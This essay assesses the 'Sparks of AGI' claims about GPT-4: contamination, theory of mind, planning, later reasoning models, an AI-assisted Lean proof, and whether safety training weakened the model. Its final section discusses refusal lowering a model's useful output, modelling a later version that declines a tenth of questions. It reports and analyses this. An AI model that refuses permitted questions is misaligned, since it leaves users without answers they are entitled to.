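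That is a decent answer to the charge of bad faith, but it doesn't supply the missing numbers, because the team picked the failures by hand too. One genuine success is enough to show that GPT-4 can sometimes put the horn back on an altered unicorn. Supporting the paper's statement that GPT-4's performance was "strikingly close to human-level" requires questions chosen without the model in mind, and people to compare it with.

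Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*, ran a test of this kind at the University of Tübingen. They had written an algorithms exam for second-year students before they thought of giving it to ChatGPT. They copied the answers of the older model, GPT-3.5, onto an exam sheet by hand and mixed it in with the sheets of about 200 students. Ten teaching assistants marked one exercise each, unaware that ChatGPT's answers were included. GPT-3.5 scored 20.5 points out of 40, with a pass mark of 20, and would have scored exactly 20 if one assistant had noticed a mistake.

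GPT-4 then took the same exam and got 24 points, compared with a student average of 23.9. The marking wasn't blind this time, so the score is only an estimate, but it came from people outside both companies, covered a whole exam, and supports the more modest half of what "Sparks of AGI" claimed. The results were also uneven. GPT-4 got no points on two of the ten exercises. GPT-3.5 had done very well on a dynamic programming exercise that students tended to find hard, and badly on questions about how standard algorithms work, which were among the easiest for students.

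Bordt and von Luxburg didn't conclude that either model understood computer science. They thought it reasonable to assume that the models had trained on many similar exercises with worked solutions, which are widely available online.

### Problems GPT-4 had probably seen

The objection that GPT-4 may have seen test material in training has the best evidence behind it. OpenAI found that parts of the BIG-bench benchmark had accidentally got into the training data. It also deliberately included part of the practice set of GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, in GPT-4's pre-training data. Using a practice set isn't cheating, but it means GPT-4 had already trained on similar questions when it scored 92% on the GSM-8K test.

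Programming contests allow a cleaner check because every problem has a date. Horace He, a software engineer, found that GPT-4 solved all ten easy problems from before 2021 on the contest website Codeforces, but none of ten recent easy ones. If age made no difference and GPT-4 solved ten of the twenty, the chance that all ten would be the old ones is 1 in 184,756.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reported this in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, looked for the point where the change occurred by giving GPT-4 easy problems from different parts of 2021. It regularly solved those from before 5 September and none from after 12 September, which fits the September 2021 cut-off of its training data. Codeforces might have made its easy problems harder over the years, but it is unlikely to have done so within one week. When they entered only a problem's title, GPT-4 also gave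 a link to the exact contest it came from, although it had no internet access.

OpenAI used recent Codeforces problems for its own report, so memory couldn't help much, and GPT-4 did very badly. Its rating was 392, below the fifth percentile of contestants. GPT-3.5 had a rating of 260. The same report has results for the practice website LeetCode:

| LeetCode problems | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
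| Easy | 31 of 41 | 12 of 41 |
| Medium | 21 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Hard | 3 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

Bubeck said in the same month that GPT-4 was "absolutely superhuman at coding" and had beaten all the human users on a mock Amazon interview. Both sets of results can be true, because interview questions are short, companies reuse the same few types, and explanations of how to solve them are easy to find. A contest problem usually needs an idea that the contestant hasn't seen in that form. Bubeck's team also had a different version of the model. But a programmer who fails 42 of 45 hard practice problems is not superhuman at coding in general, so Bubeck's claim went well beyond the evidence.

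These grounds don't justify dismissing all of GPT-4's results. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on easy and medium problems. Contamination is also least of a problem for the tests the Sparks team valued most, in which they altered a drawing or a story so that a memorized answer would no longer fit.

### Exams written for people

Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no clean way to sort the professional exam questions by date, so they couldn't repeat the experiment on them. They looked at OpenAI's method for finding contaminated questions. OpenAI removed spaces and symbols, took three random strings of 50 characters from each question, and searched the training data for an exact match. This search could miss a copy of the question with different names and figures. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested measuring how similar two texts are in meaning, but they admitted that any cutoff for too much similarity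 would be subjective.

They acknowledged some exceptions. Judging by its outside collaborators, OpenAI seems to have had a fresh bar exam, and a separate paper by Microsoft and OpenAI on the US medical licensing exam used questions from behind a paywall. Correct answers don't always depend on familiar wording, either. AI researcher Melanie Mitchell had found that small changes to a business-school question caused GPT-3.5 to answer incorrectly. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's post gave GPT-4 the same altered question several times and reported a correct answer every time.

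Even if a model has never seen the questions, a good score is evidence of intelligence only if the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what people use it to measure. Bender complained that "Sparks of AGI" used one test after another without showing that any of them measured intelligence in a language model. She told her listeners that she hadn't read all 154 pages, so her verdict on the whole paper deserves some caution, but this point doesn't depend on the details. Her objection also resembles Bubeck's own warning about the Amazon interview.

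Lawyers raised a practical version of this objection. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, a researcher named Martinez notes that GPT-4 had particular trouble, compared with practising lawyers, on the essays, the part of the exam closest to a lawyer's daily work. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that professional exams in general give too much weight to subject knowledge, which is what language models are good at. They would rather see studies of professionals who use the tools in their jobs.

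### Attempts to define and score AGI

People kept using the word despite these objections. Later in 2023, two well-known computer scientists, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, wrote that current language models had already achieved "the most important parts" of AGI. Bender and Hanna read the essay aloud on their podcast and noticed that its first paragraph linked to the Sparks paper as a reference, though that paper had called GPT-4 incomplete.

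Most researchers didn't accept this. Fortune (2025) reports a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which more than three-quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about where a method would lead, so a respondent could have agreed and still thought GPT-4 was quite intelligent. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that AGI had already arrived. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* explains the disagreement by noting that specialists in computing, cognitive science, policy and ethics often mean different things by "AGI".

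Several position papers from these years object to AGI as a goal, regardless of how well a model scores. They argue that engineers can test a system only against a stated purpose, so they cannot test a system that is supposed to do everything or show that it is safe. Other critics add that which kinds of intelligence are worth building is a political question, and that a technical definition of AGI hides this.

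In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his co-authors tried to remove the vagueness. They defined AGI as an AI at least as versatile and skilled at mental tasks as a well-educated adult, and split the definition into ten abilities worth 10% each. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains that this scheme is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists use to sort human mental abilities into broad groups, whereas the earlier argument over AI had mostly ignored psychologists' knowledge of how to measure intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%.

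A claim of this sort can at least be proved wrong, so it answers Marcus. It also agrees with the Sparks paper about GPT-4's biggest gap, since neither model got any points for storing long-term memories. The total is harder to interpret because weighting the abilities equally is a choice, and the tests can't show that it is the right one. A system with perfect marks in nine abilities and no lasting memory would score 90%, yet it would forget each morning what it had learned at work the day before.

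In December 2025, Bender and Hanna criticized a paper that defines AGI by a list of ten abilities with tests. They called it a "paper shaped object", as they had called the Sparks paper, and suspected it was written in response to the complaint that AGI has no defined scope, to hide the problem rather than fix it. That seems too harsh, because the list does give the word a scope, although critics may well think it the wrong one.

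*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, criticizes the assumption, shared by many who use the word "AGI", that intelligences can be ranked from lower to higher, with narrow AI below people and AGI at about their level. Bubeck's description of GPT-4 does not fit this ranking well. He said that the model could solve Olympiad-level mathematics problems and also make primary-school mistakes in addition, and that this was a different type of intelligence from ours. If so, "early AGI" may be a poor name for it, because "early" suggests a lower position on the same scale.

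Two philosophers and two other researchers also defended the bolder view in a *Nature* commentary, arguing that "by reasonable standards" artificial systems with general intelligence already exist. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they thought the conclusion straightforward once people make fair comparisons and stop treating humans as the measure of everything. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* replies that behaving as if one had an ability is sometimes not enough. For instance, a model can produce consoling words for a lonely person but can't keep that person company. The example works well for companionship but has less force for mathematics, where the correctness of a proof doesn't depend on who or what wrote it.

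### The lawsuit and the contract clause

The definition of AGI also had commercial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. Their original agreement licensed OpenAI's technology to Microsoft only up to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it.

Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, cited the Sparks paper in a lawsuit he filed in California in February 2024. He argued that GPT-4 was already an AGI, so Microsoft had no right to it, and his complaint quoted the paper as the view of Microsoft's own researchers. Lifeboat Foundation's *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* groups the question of whether GPT-4 is an "AGI algorithm" with the Sparks claim and an announcement by current and former Google executives that AGI is "already here".

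"Sparks of AGI" was weak evidence for Musk. It said GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an incomplete AGI, and a contract that excludes AGI doesn't obviously exclude an incomplete one. OpenAI's charter sets a much higher bar for AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Bubeck's team never said GPT-4 was anywhere near that. OpenAI denied that GPT-4 was an AGI. Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, before the judge had ruled on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, so the court never decided whether GPT-4 was an AGI. He sued again in federal court that August, mainly over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins.

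The companies then removed the word from their contract in steps. In October 2025 they agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They revised the agreement again soon afterwards. By September 2026 AGI was no longer a contractual trigger, according to press briefing remarks by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

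### Brockman's "AGI era"

Brockman held the launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era."

Siegler, a technology columnist, took this as an admission that AGI had become a marketing term, which OpenAI could use to its advantage without losing anything because no contract was attached to it. He found the tone flippant and expected the headlines to feed a growing public backlash against AI, even though nothing was going to change overnight. He complained that his own computer still couldn't arrange his mother's trip home from the airport. He didn't deny the progress, and he thought OpenAI's remark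 that older models had helped to supervise Astra's training might matter far more than any declaration.

Brockman's "not unreasonable to feel" is about as strong a claim as the 2023 paper's "could reasonably be viewed", and just as hard to refute. He also suggested that people looking back in a few years might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model, which postpones any test of the claim.

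The outside reaction also repeated the older objections. In October 2026, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that independent researchers and benchmark makers said opaque testing obscured how reliable Astra was. They also said that its record scores depended on heavy prompt tuning. Bubeck's team, by contrast, had claimed that GPT-4 needed no special prompting.

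## How the claimed abilities and limits held up

Other researchers tested individual claims that Bubeck's team had made about what GPT-4 could and couldn't do. They used the released model or its later snapshots, so their results bear more on the team's general claims than on what the team saw in its own sessions with the early version.

### Theory of mind

A dispute over how well language models track people's beliefs began a month before the Sparks paper. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported that a version of GPT-3.5 did about as well as nine-year-old children on false-belief stories. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed small details in Kosinski's stories.

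In one story, Sam reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn that she has never seen before and can't see inside. The correct answer is that she expects chocolate, and GPT-3.5 gave it. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability to "chocolate" as the end of the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of". The probability was 98% in a version where Sam couldn't read, and 87% in one where she had filled the bag and written the label herself. Ullman had reported one more failure in an earlier draft, but it turned out to depend on an accidental double space in the prompt.

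Ullman thinks a few failures among many successes should count for more than they would in an average score, and compares the model to a machine that has supposedly learned to multiply. If the machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, people shouldn't give it 99%, because a machine that had learned the general method would have solved the harder problem too.

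That argument works best if the altered question requires only the ability under test. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story a little at a time to find out where models went wrong. The models often failed to make the ordinary inference that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. A model could make that mistake and still keep track of beliefs once the story spelled out who knew what. But Ullman treats the link between seeing and knowing, which young children already grasp, as part of theory of mind, so in his view the mistake would still be a failure of theory of mind.

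Ullman tested only GPT-3.5, but one of his questions allows a rough comparison with GPT-4 because it uses the story of John, Mark and the cat that Peter Lee had also tried. Ullman asked where Mark thinks the cat is, although Mark had moved it to the box himself. GPT-3.5 wrongly put 99% on the basket. GPT-4 had correctly told Lee that Mark would think the cat was in the box, though that was a single answer.

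Kosinski later ran a much stricter study of eleven models, with 40 tasks written for it. Each task had eight stories: one involving a false belief, three closely matched ones involving a true belief, and reversed versions of all four. A model passed a task only if it got all eight right, so one that had only learned to name the place where the object isn't would fail. A model that guessed between two answers for each story would pass one task in $2^8 = 256$ on average.

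The June 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks, about the level of six-year-olds in earlier studies, and GPT-3.5 passed 20%. Because a model must get all eight stories right to pass a task, the gap between the two models is larger than it would be on single stories. If a model gets each story right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it passes a task with probability $p^8$. A pass rate of 75% then means getting about 96% of single stories right, and a pass rate of 20% means about 82%.

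Bubeck said he couldn't tell GPT-4 from an adult, and a six-year-old's level is well short of that. The best support for his remark is *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024), which compared language models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people, or better, at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did badly at recognising faux pas, in which someone says something tactless without knowing it. The researchers attributed this to GPT-4 being too cautious about committing to an answer.

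LLaMA2, a model from Meta, beat the human participants only on the faux pas test. Suspicious of this result, Strachan and his colleagues varied how likely it was that the speaker knew the fact that made the remark offensive. LLaMA2's advantage proved illusory, possibly because the model tended to attribute ignorance to people whatever the story said. The speaker in a standard faux pas story is ignorant, so a model with that habit would answer every one correctly.

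Passing these tests shows that a model can often predict, from a written description, what people will believe. That ability is useful, and GPT-4 clearly had more of it than GPT-3.5, but the tests don't show how a model gets its answer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that the older collections of tests were probably in GPT-4's training data. It also describes work in which large models like GPT-4 passed the original version of a harder test, about what one person thinks another believes, but did not always pass reworded versions.

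Ullman had argued in advance that even a perfect score wouldn't settle whether a model has a theory of mind. In his view, psychologists can trust the tests for children and still doubt a machine that passes, because children have heard far less language than a model has processed and their minds probably have a different structure. Kosinski thinks this is inconsistent, and that anyone who accepts the tests for people should accept them for models. Ullman's position is defensible, because people judge a behaviour partly by what produces it, and a recorded "have a nice day" isn't friendly. But it means that no result on these tests could ever count for much in a model's favour. Later work supports Bubeck's claim about GPT-4's behaviour for several kinds of question, though not all, but whether GPT-4 "has" a theory of mind depends on something the tests don't measure.

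### A proof marked by eye

False-belief stories have agreed answers, but the Sparks team had to judge much of GPT-4's mathematics by reading it. The forum argument over the proof about the function $g$ shows how unreliable that can be. The team had called the proof correct, while the reader on the forum called it first wrong and then incomplete, though it was only a few lines long and all of them knew enough mathematics to follow it.

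The gap was at the hardest point of the argument. GPT-4 had also used the same letter for different numbers, and once referred to the uniqueness of $y$ given $y$. The reader who had objected said that a student who left this gap might have understood the step and omitted it, or might have only hoped it was true. The written argument would look the same either way. In the Microsoft Research podcast, Bubeck described a skipped step in arithmetic as a "hallucination by omission", meaning that the model behaves as if the step weren't needed. The missing inequality fits that description, though the omitted step happened to be true.

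Someone who already knows that a theorem is true can easily fill a gap in its proof without noticing, and such generous marking wasn't unique to Microsoft. The same reader mentioned a sample proof by Google's mathematical language model, Minerva, containing the claim that the square of a real number is positive, which is false for zero.

The reader suggested writing each statement in two versions, one true and one altered slightly to make it false, and asking a model to prove each version or find a counterexample. For example, $x^2 + y^2 \ge 2xy$ holds for all real numbers, but $x^2 + y^2 > 2xy$ fails whenever $x = y$. A model that can produce a plausible argument for anything will "prove" both. The reader exempted formal proofs, which a computer checks line by line, and that exception became important three years later.

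### Independent tests of planning

The Sparks paper's evidence that GPT-4 couldn't plan consisted of a few puzzles. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues tested for the same limit on hundreds of problems and used a program to check every plan.

Most of their problems came from Blocksworld, a standard exercise in AI research. There are a few coloured blocks on a table, and the planner has to stack some of them in a given order. It can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. Most people find this easy with three to five blocks. GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 problems, or 34%, after seeing one worked example. People did much better in a separate experiment.

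The researchers also showed GPT-4 an example that tracked every block's position after each move, and asked it to do the same. It then solved 214 problems. Writing out the steps made almost no difference here, though it had helped GPT-4 greatly with arithmetic.

They then renamed the actions and objects, which makes no difference to a conventional planning program because it ignores names. GPT-4 solved 26 of the 600 problems when the names were misleading and 12 when they were random strings of letters. Its average across all the problem types was about 12%. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) concludes that such models are more likely doing "approximate retrieval of plans" than planning.

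Valmeekam and colleagues draw a distinction that helps explain why GPT-4 did so well with the stack of eggs and the kitchen leak. They divide planning into knowing which actions are possible and what they do, and ordering those actions so that none interferes with another. Recipes and wedding plans mostly need the first, which a model can learn from the web, and people judge them leniently. The Sparks team's everyday examples were more like recipes than like Blocksworld.

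The researchers also warn about tests in which a person keeps pointing out a model's errors until it succeeds, because the person may be doing the planning. They compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's cues. GPT-4's plans did improve when a program, rather than a person, reported the errors. A conventional planner also found a correct plan in fewer steps when it started from one of GPT-4's faulty plans than when it started from an empty or random one.

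These results confirm the limit that the Sparks paper reported, and they are better evidence than the digit puzzle because Blocksworld needs no arithmetic. But they raise a problem for Bubeck's explanation that GPT-4 failed because it wrote one word after another and couldn't revise. A renamed problem needs the same moves in the same order as the original, so if word-by-word writing were the whole obstacle, GPT-4 should have done about equally badly on both.

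### Common tasks and rare ones

McCoy, Yao and colleagues offered an explanation for the gap later in 2023, in *Embers of Autoregression*. The title is a reply to the Sparks paper, which they cite, and "autoregression" means next-word prediction. They argue that a system trained to predict internet text should do better when the task is common in such text and when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even where likelihood has nothing to do with correctness.

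A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It makes a good test because every shift is equally easy in principle, but a shift of 13 is over a hundred times more common online than a shift of 12. The researchers encoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with each shift. GPT-4 decoded the shift-13 version perfectly, but for the shift-12 version it gave "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

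GPT-4's wrong answer is good English, which suggests that the likelihood of a sentence influenced it more than the letters did. When the researchers varied only the probability of the hidden text, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sequences and 13% of the unlikely ones. Arithmetic showed a similar pattern. When asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, GPT-4 correctly gave 622.4. When asked to multiply it by 7/5 and add 31, a formula with no special use, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. It correctly reversed a list of words 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence, and 53% of the time when it wasn't.

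Rarity may also explain some of the failures reported in the Sparks paper. GPT-4 called the functions that worked backwards, which are rare variants of common tools, as if they were the ordinary ones. Renamed Blocksworld is likewise a rare variant of a problem that textbooks have used for decades. McCoy and his co-authors argue that tests designed for people tend to reveal what a model shares with people and to miss weaknesses that people don't have, such as being able to shift letters by 13 but struggling to shift them by 12.

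"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-4 on tasks chosen because the model was expected to struggle with them, so the percentages don't describe its everyday reliability. The paper also left fine-tuning out of its analysis, on the grounds that next-word training is much the longer phase. It doesn't deny that GPT-4 could do new things, but it shows that accuracy fell as a task became less familiar. That weakens the inference from one impressive success, such as drawing a unicorn in TikZ, to a general ability.

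### Models trained to reason

If Bubeck is right that the model failed because it had to answer without drafting, a model that can draft first should overcome those failures. If McCoy is right that next-word training left a lasting bias towards common tasks and likely text, some failures should remain even with drafting.

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first version of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems through a chain of thought, the long working it writes out before its answer. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their earlier tests on o1.

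Both predictions were partly right. o1 did much better than earlier models, especially on rare variants of tasks. Earlier models were far worse at making an acronym from the second letter of each word than from the first, but o1 scored 99.9% using second letters and 100% using first letters. It used far more tokens on the second-letter version, though, which suggests that this version was still harder for it. When the researchers made the tasks more difficult, the gap in accuracy returned. For example, when all the words began with the same letter, o1 was worse at sorting them into reverse alphabetical order than into normal order. On the shift cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely text to 92% for the most likely.

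Planning improved later and by more. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new problems of eight types from a planning competition for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025). The problems were much harder than Valmeekam's, with up to 477 blocks instead of five. The models had no tools, and a program checked their plans. The researchers added newer models in 2026.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
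|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 360 | 0 of 360 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner tested | 234 | 234 |

The comparison doesn't include GPT-4, but GPT-4.1, a newer model without GPT-5's training in reasoning, still failed nearly every problem. On the older, easier kind of problem, *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, averaged 97%. The test set included disguised Blocksworld problems of the kind GPT-4 had nearly always failed.

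The models still solved fewer problems when the names were random, as McCoy's argument would predict. GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 6% fewer. Gemini's written working showed that it often recognised a disguised problem from its structure, so it may have drawn on similar problems from its training. That can't be the main reason it did well, because on the four problem types it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems than before the names were changed.

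The comparison with conventional planners needs some care. The planners had one processor core and half an hour per problem, and usually needed only seconds, whereas the language models ran on large clusters of specialised chips. Gemini's lead also came from certain types of problem. It solved 44 of 45 problems about making and serving sandwiches, against 23 for Scorpion Maidu, but only 16 of 45 about planetary rovers, against 31. Any plan that worked counted as a solution, however long it was. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the stacks, which always works but may take many unnecessary moves.

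Reasoning models still produce one token after another, so word-by-word writing was not, strictly speaking, the obstacle. These models can make an attempt, find the mistake and try something else before they give an answer. A trained chain of thought comes fairly close to the slower, deliberative process that the Sparks paper had proposed, although the same network writes both the working and the answer.

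The step-by-step prompt didn't rescue GPT-4 in Blocksworld, so having room to write wasn't enough by itself. OpenAI had to train its later models to use that room well, and Corrêa and colleagues think this training is the likely cause of GPT-5's leap. Outsiders can't be sure, because GPT-5 also differs from GPT-4.1 in ways that OpenAI hasn't described. The evidence fits a weaker version of Bubeck's view, in which GPT-4 did worse because it had to commit itself early and had never learned to use a draft.

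### Proving unknown theorems

Bubeck's decisive test was the proof of an unknown theorem, rather than any of these abilities. He told Microsoft Research in March 2023 that such a proof would be a "very clean and clear demonstration". He thought it plausible that a later system would produce one, but wasn't sure. He expected the existing training method to seriously limit discovery, and suggested connecting a model to some kind of simulator so that it could run experiments and produce its own data.

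His example was the Riemann hypothesis. He imagined GPT-5 proving it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, using concepts that no human could understand. He guessed that the hypothesis would then count as proved, but asked whether that was what people had wanted.

The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the function

$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$

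which mathematicians extend to complex numbers where the sum itself has no finite value. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the hypothesis places every number at which the function equals zero on a single line, where the real part of $s$ is ½. This gives very tight control over the prime numbers. The count of primes up to $x$ then differs from a standard estimate by at most a constant times $\sqrt{x}\,\log x$.

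AI systems passed Bubeck's test in 2026, first on other problems. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, according to *Milestone*, the company's list of its main research results. The conjecture concerned the 80-year-old unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities that maintain the Lean language and its main library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct.

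Four checks together deal with most of what went wrong when people marked GPT-4's proof by eye. The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in the library, where experts had vetted it, so Alpöge couldn't have proved something subtly different by accident. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that its final theorem was the library's statement. Several programs then checked the logic, including two that have been proved unable to accept a false argument. These programs worked from an inert copy of the proof, in case the code contained anything malicious.

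*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a further check at the University of Waterloo, which found no errors in any of the 175,187 files. By contrast, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that a 940-page human-written draft on the same problem, by another mathematician, appeared on the same day, and that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

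Bubeck's worry about understanding also came true, at least for now. Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge did not release an ordinary paper. Rubinstein has produced a 265-page working guide with the help of three AI systems, but it leaves thirteen of the necessary hypotheses unproved and takes some results straight from the Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities say they look forward to work explaining the proof's new ideas. Several mathematicians expect the argument to become much simpler, so the problem may be temporary.

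Bubeck imagined a model that did the work by itself, but here Alpöge and Claude share the credit. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques and found the right setting for them over months of work with Claude, which got far ahead of him towards the end. OpenAI's results involved less human guidance. Torres notes that the company released 377 of them in October, most from a single prompt. Both cases refute the view that a system built on next-word prediction can only rearrange what people already know.

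The later models' successes don't show that GPT-4 was an early AGI. Bubeck chose the test because GPT-4 failed it, and the models that passed had training that GPT-4 lacked. GPT-4 did come before more capable models of the same general design, but so did GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which also learned by predicting the next word. If that were enough to make a model an early AGI, GPT-2 would be one too. For the paper's claim to be interesting, GPT-4 must already have had a general intelligence in incomplete form, and only its own performance can be evidence of that. GPT-4 did well on tests of false beliefs, but it failed about two-thirds of the Blocksworld problems with five blocks or fewer.

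## Where the claim of a weakened GPT-4 came from

The claim that safety training weakened GPT-4 goes back to the unicorns Bubeck asked it to draw. According to second-hand accounts of his MIT talk on 22 March 2023, eight days after the public release, he repeated the request while OpenAI worked on the model. He said the drawings improved for a time, then got worse once OpenAI began training the model for safety.

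### The remark at MIT

Those accounts are paraphrases, so they don't show how firmly he put it, or whether he meant that safety training caused the weakening or only that the two happened at the same time. The talk reached people well beyond MIT. Don Norman linked to the 48-minute recording in his April essay *GPT-4* and told readers it was extremely important to watch it.

Bubeck told Microsoft Research that he thought of the unicorn request because his three-year-old daughter was a huge fan of unicorns. He hadn't designed it as a measure of progress. He typed it into the Playground, an OpenAI web page where developers can send a prompt straight to a model and adjust its settings.

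The dates complicate the usual reading of his remark. OpenAI said that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and that it had been "iteratively improving" the model since. Microsoft's researchers first saw GPT-4 in September. If they were getting up-to-date versions, the unicorn drawings improved while OpenAI was already fine-tuning the model, so some fine-tuning probably made them better before any of it made them worse. Microsoft may instead have received older checkpoints, with part of the improvement coming from the end of next-word training.

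It is also hard to say when safety training "began", because OpenAI mixed it in with the rest of fine-tuning. Bubeck worked at Microsoft and couldn't see the training. Someone at OpenAI may well have told him what had changed, but he couldn't have worked it out from the drawings alone.

In the podcast, he listed human feedback among several "small patches" that might reduce how often the model made things up. That is compatible with the MIT remark, since the same training could make a model more truthful but worse at drawing.

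### How the claim grew

*Microsoft Research Paper Claims Sparks of Artificial*, a long early review of the Sparks paper, mentions that the team used an early version of GPT-4 without image input. The reviewer doubted that this affected the conclusions much.

By May the difference between the versions was in the news. Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance*, which drew on a *New York Times* story about the paper, said outside experts couldn't verify the paper's claims because the team had tested a version that "had not yet been fine-tuned". It added that, according to Microsoft, the public system was less powerful than the tested version.

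Carmona (2023), in *Microsoft Says New A.I. Shows Signs of Human Reasoning*, summarised the same *Times* story in Spanish and described the early version more narrowly, as one that OpenAI had not yet adjusted to deal with false or sensitive material.

The two descriptions differ by a whole stage of training. A model that OpenAI had never fine-tuned would be a base model, whereas one that lacked only the adjustment for bad content could already have learned to follow instructions. The long conversations that Bubeck's group had with its version fit the second kind of model better, though they don't prove it. Someone who read only the Fox Business article could easily conclude that OpenAI fine-tuned a finished product to make it safe, when much of the fine-tuning was meant to make the model useful.

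Microsoft's statement is better evidence of a general loss of ability than the unicorn is, because Microsoft was one of the few organisations that had used both versions. But Microsoft gave no scores, and "powerful" could mean many things, including more willing to answer. The statement also conveniently gave Microsoft an answer to anyone who failed to reproduce the paper's results. But Microsoft was building the public version into its own products, so it had little to gain from calling it weaker. It is unknown whether the statement had anything to do with Bubeck's drawings.

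The most dramatic version of the claim is about concealment. *The Autopsy of the Leash*, a polemic on the newsletter site Substack, treats the Sparks paper as a record of what the public lost and describes what followed as "the systematic engineering of mediocrity". It gives the early model 1.76 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), a figure OpenAI has never published. It also says the model had not yet gone through "post-release" safety training, but the training Bubeck mentioned took place before the release.

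A separate complaint, that the public GPT-4 changed after its release, is easy to confuse with this one. In the video *Governing Superintelligence*, for example, a commentator promised evidence that GPT-4's outputs had changed within two weeks. That would be a difference between two public versions and has no bearing on the early version Microsoft tested.

### A weak, a middle and a strong claim

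People who say that safety training weakened GPT-4 may mean very different things, and the evidence they need differs just as much.

The weak claim, that some tasks suffered as a side effect of safety training, has a plausible mechanism. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the computer scientist James Zou compares fine-tuning to gene editing, where a change made for one purpose can have effects elsewhere. The article suggests that OpenAI's efforts to prevent offensive or dangerous answers may have affected other abilities in this way. However, the article discusses later versions of GPT-4, and Zou's analogy is only a reason to test for such effects.

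A decline on a single task, such as drawing unicorns, would be enough to establish the weak claim if it appeared reliably over many attempts and safety training was the only change. The claim could be true even if the released model was better at nearly everything else.

The middle claim is that the public model was clearly less able overall. To support it, someone would have to choose a broad set of tasks in advance, test both versions on it with prompts suited to each, and find that the losses outweighed the gains.

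Such a comparison has to separate ability from willingness. If $a$ is the share of questions a model attempts and $c$ is the share of those attempts that are correct, its overall score is

$s = a \times c$

Suppose the early version attempts every question and gets 80% right. A later version that refuses a tenth of the questions and answers the rest just as accurately scores 72%. Its users get fewer correct answers, even though the model is no worse at working them out.

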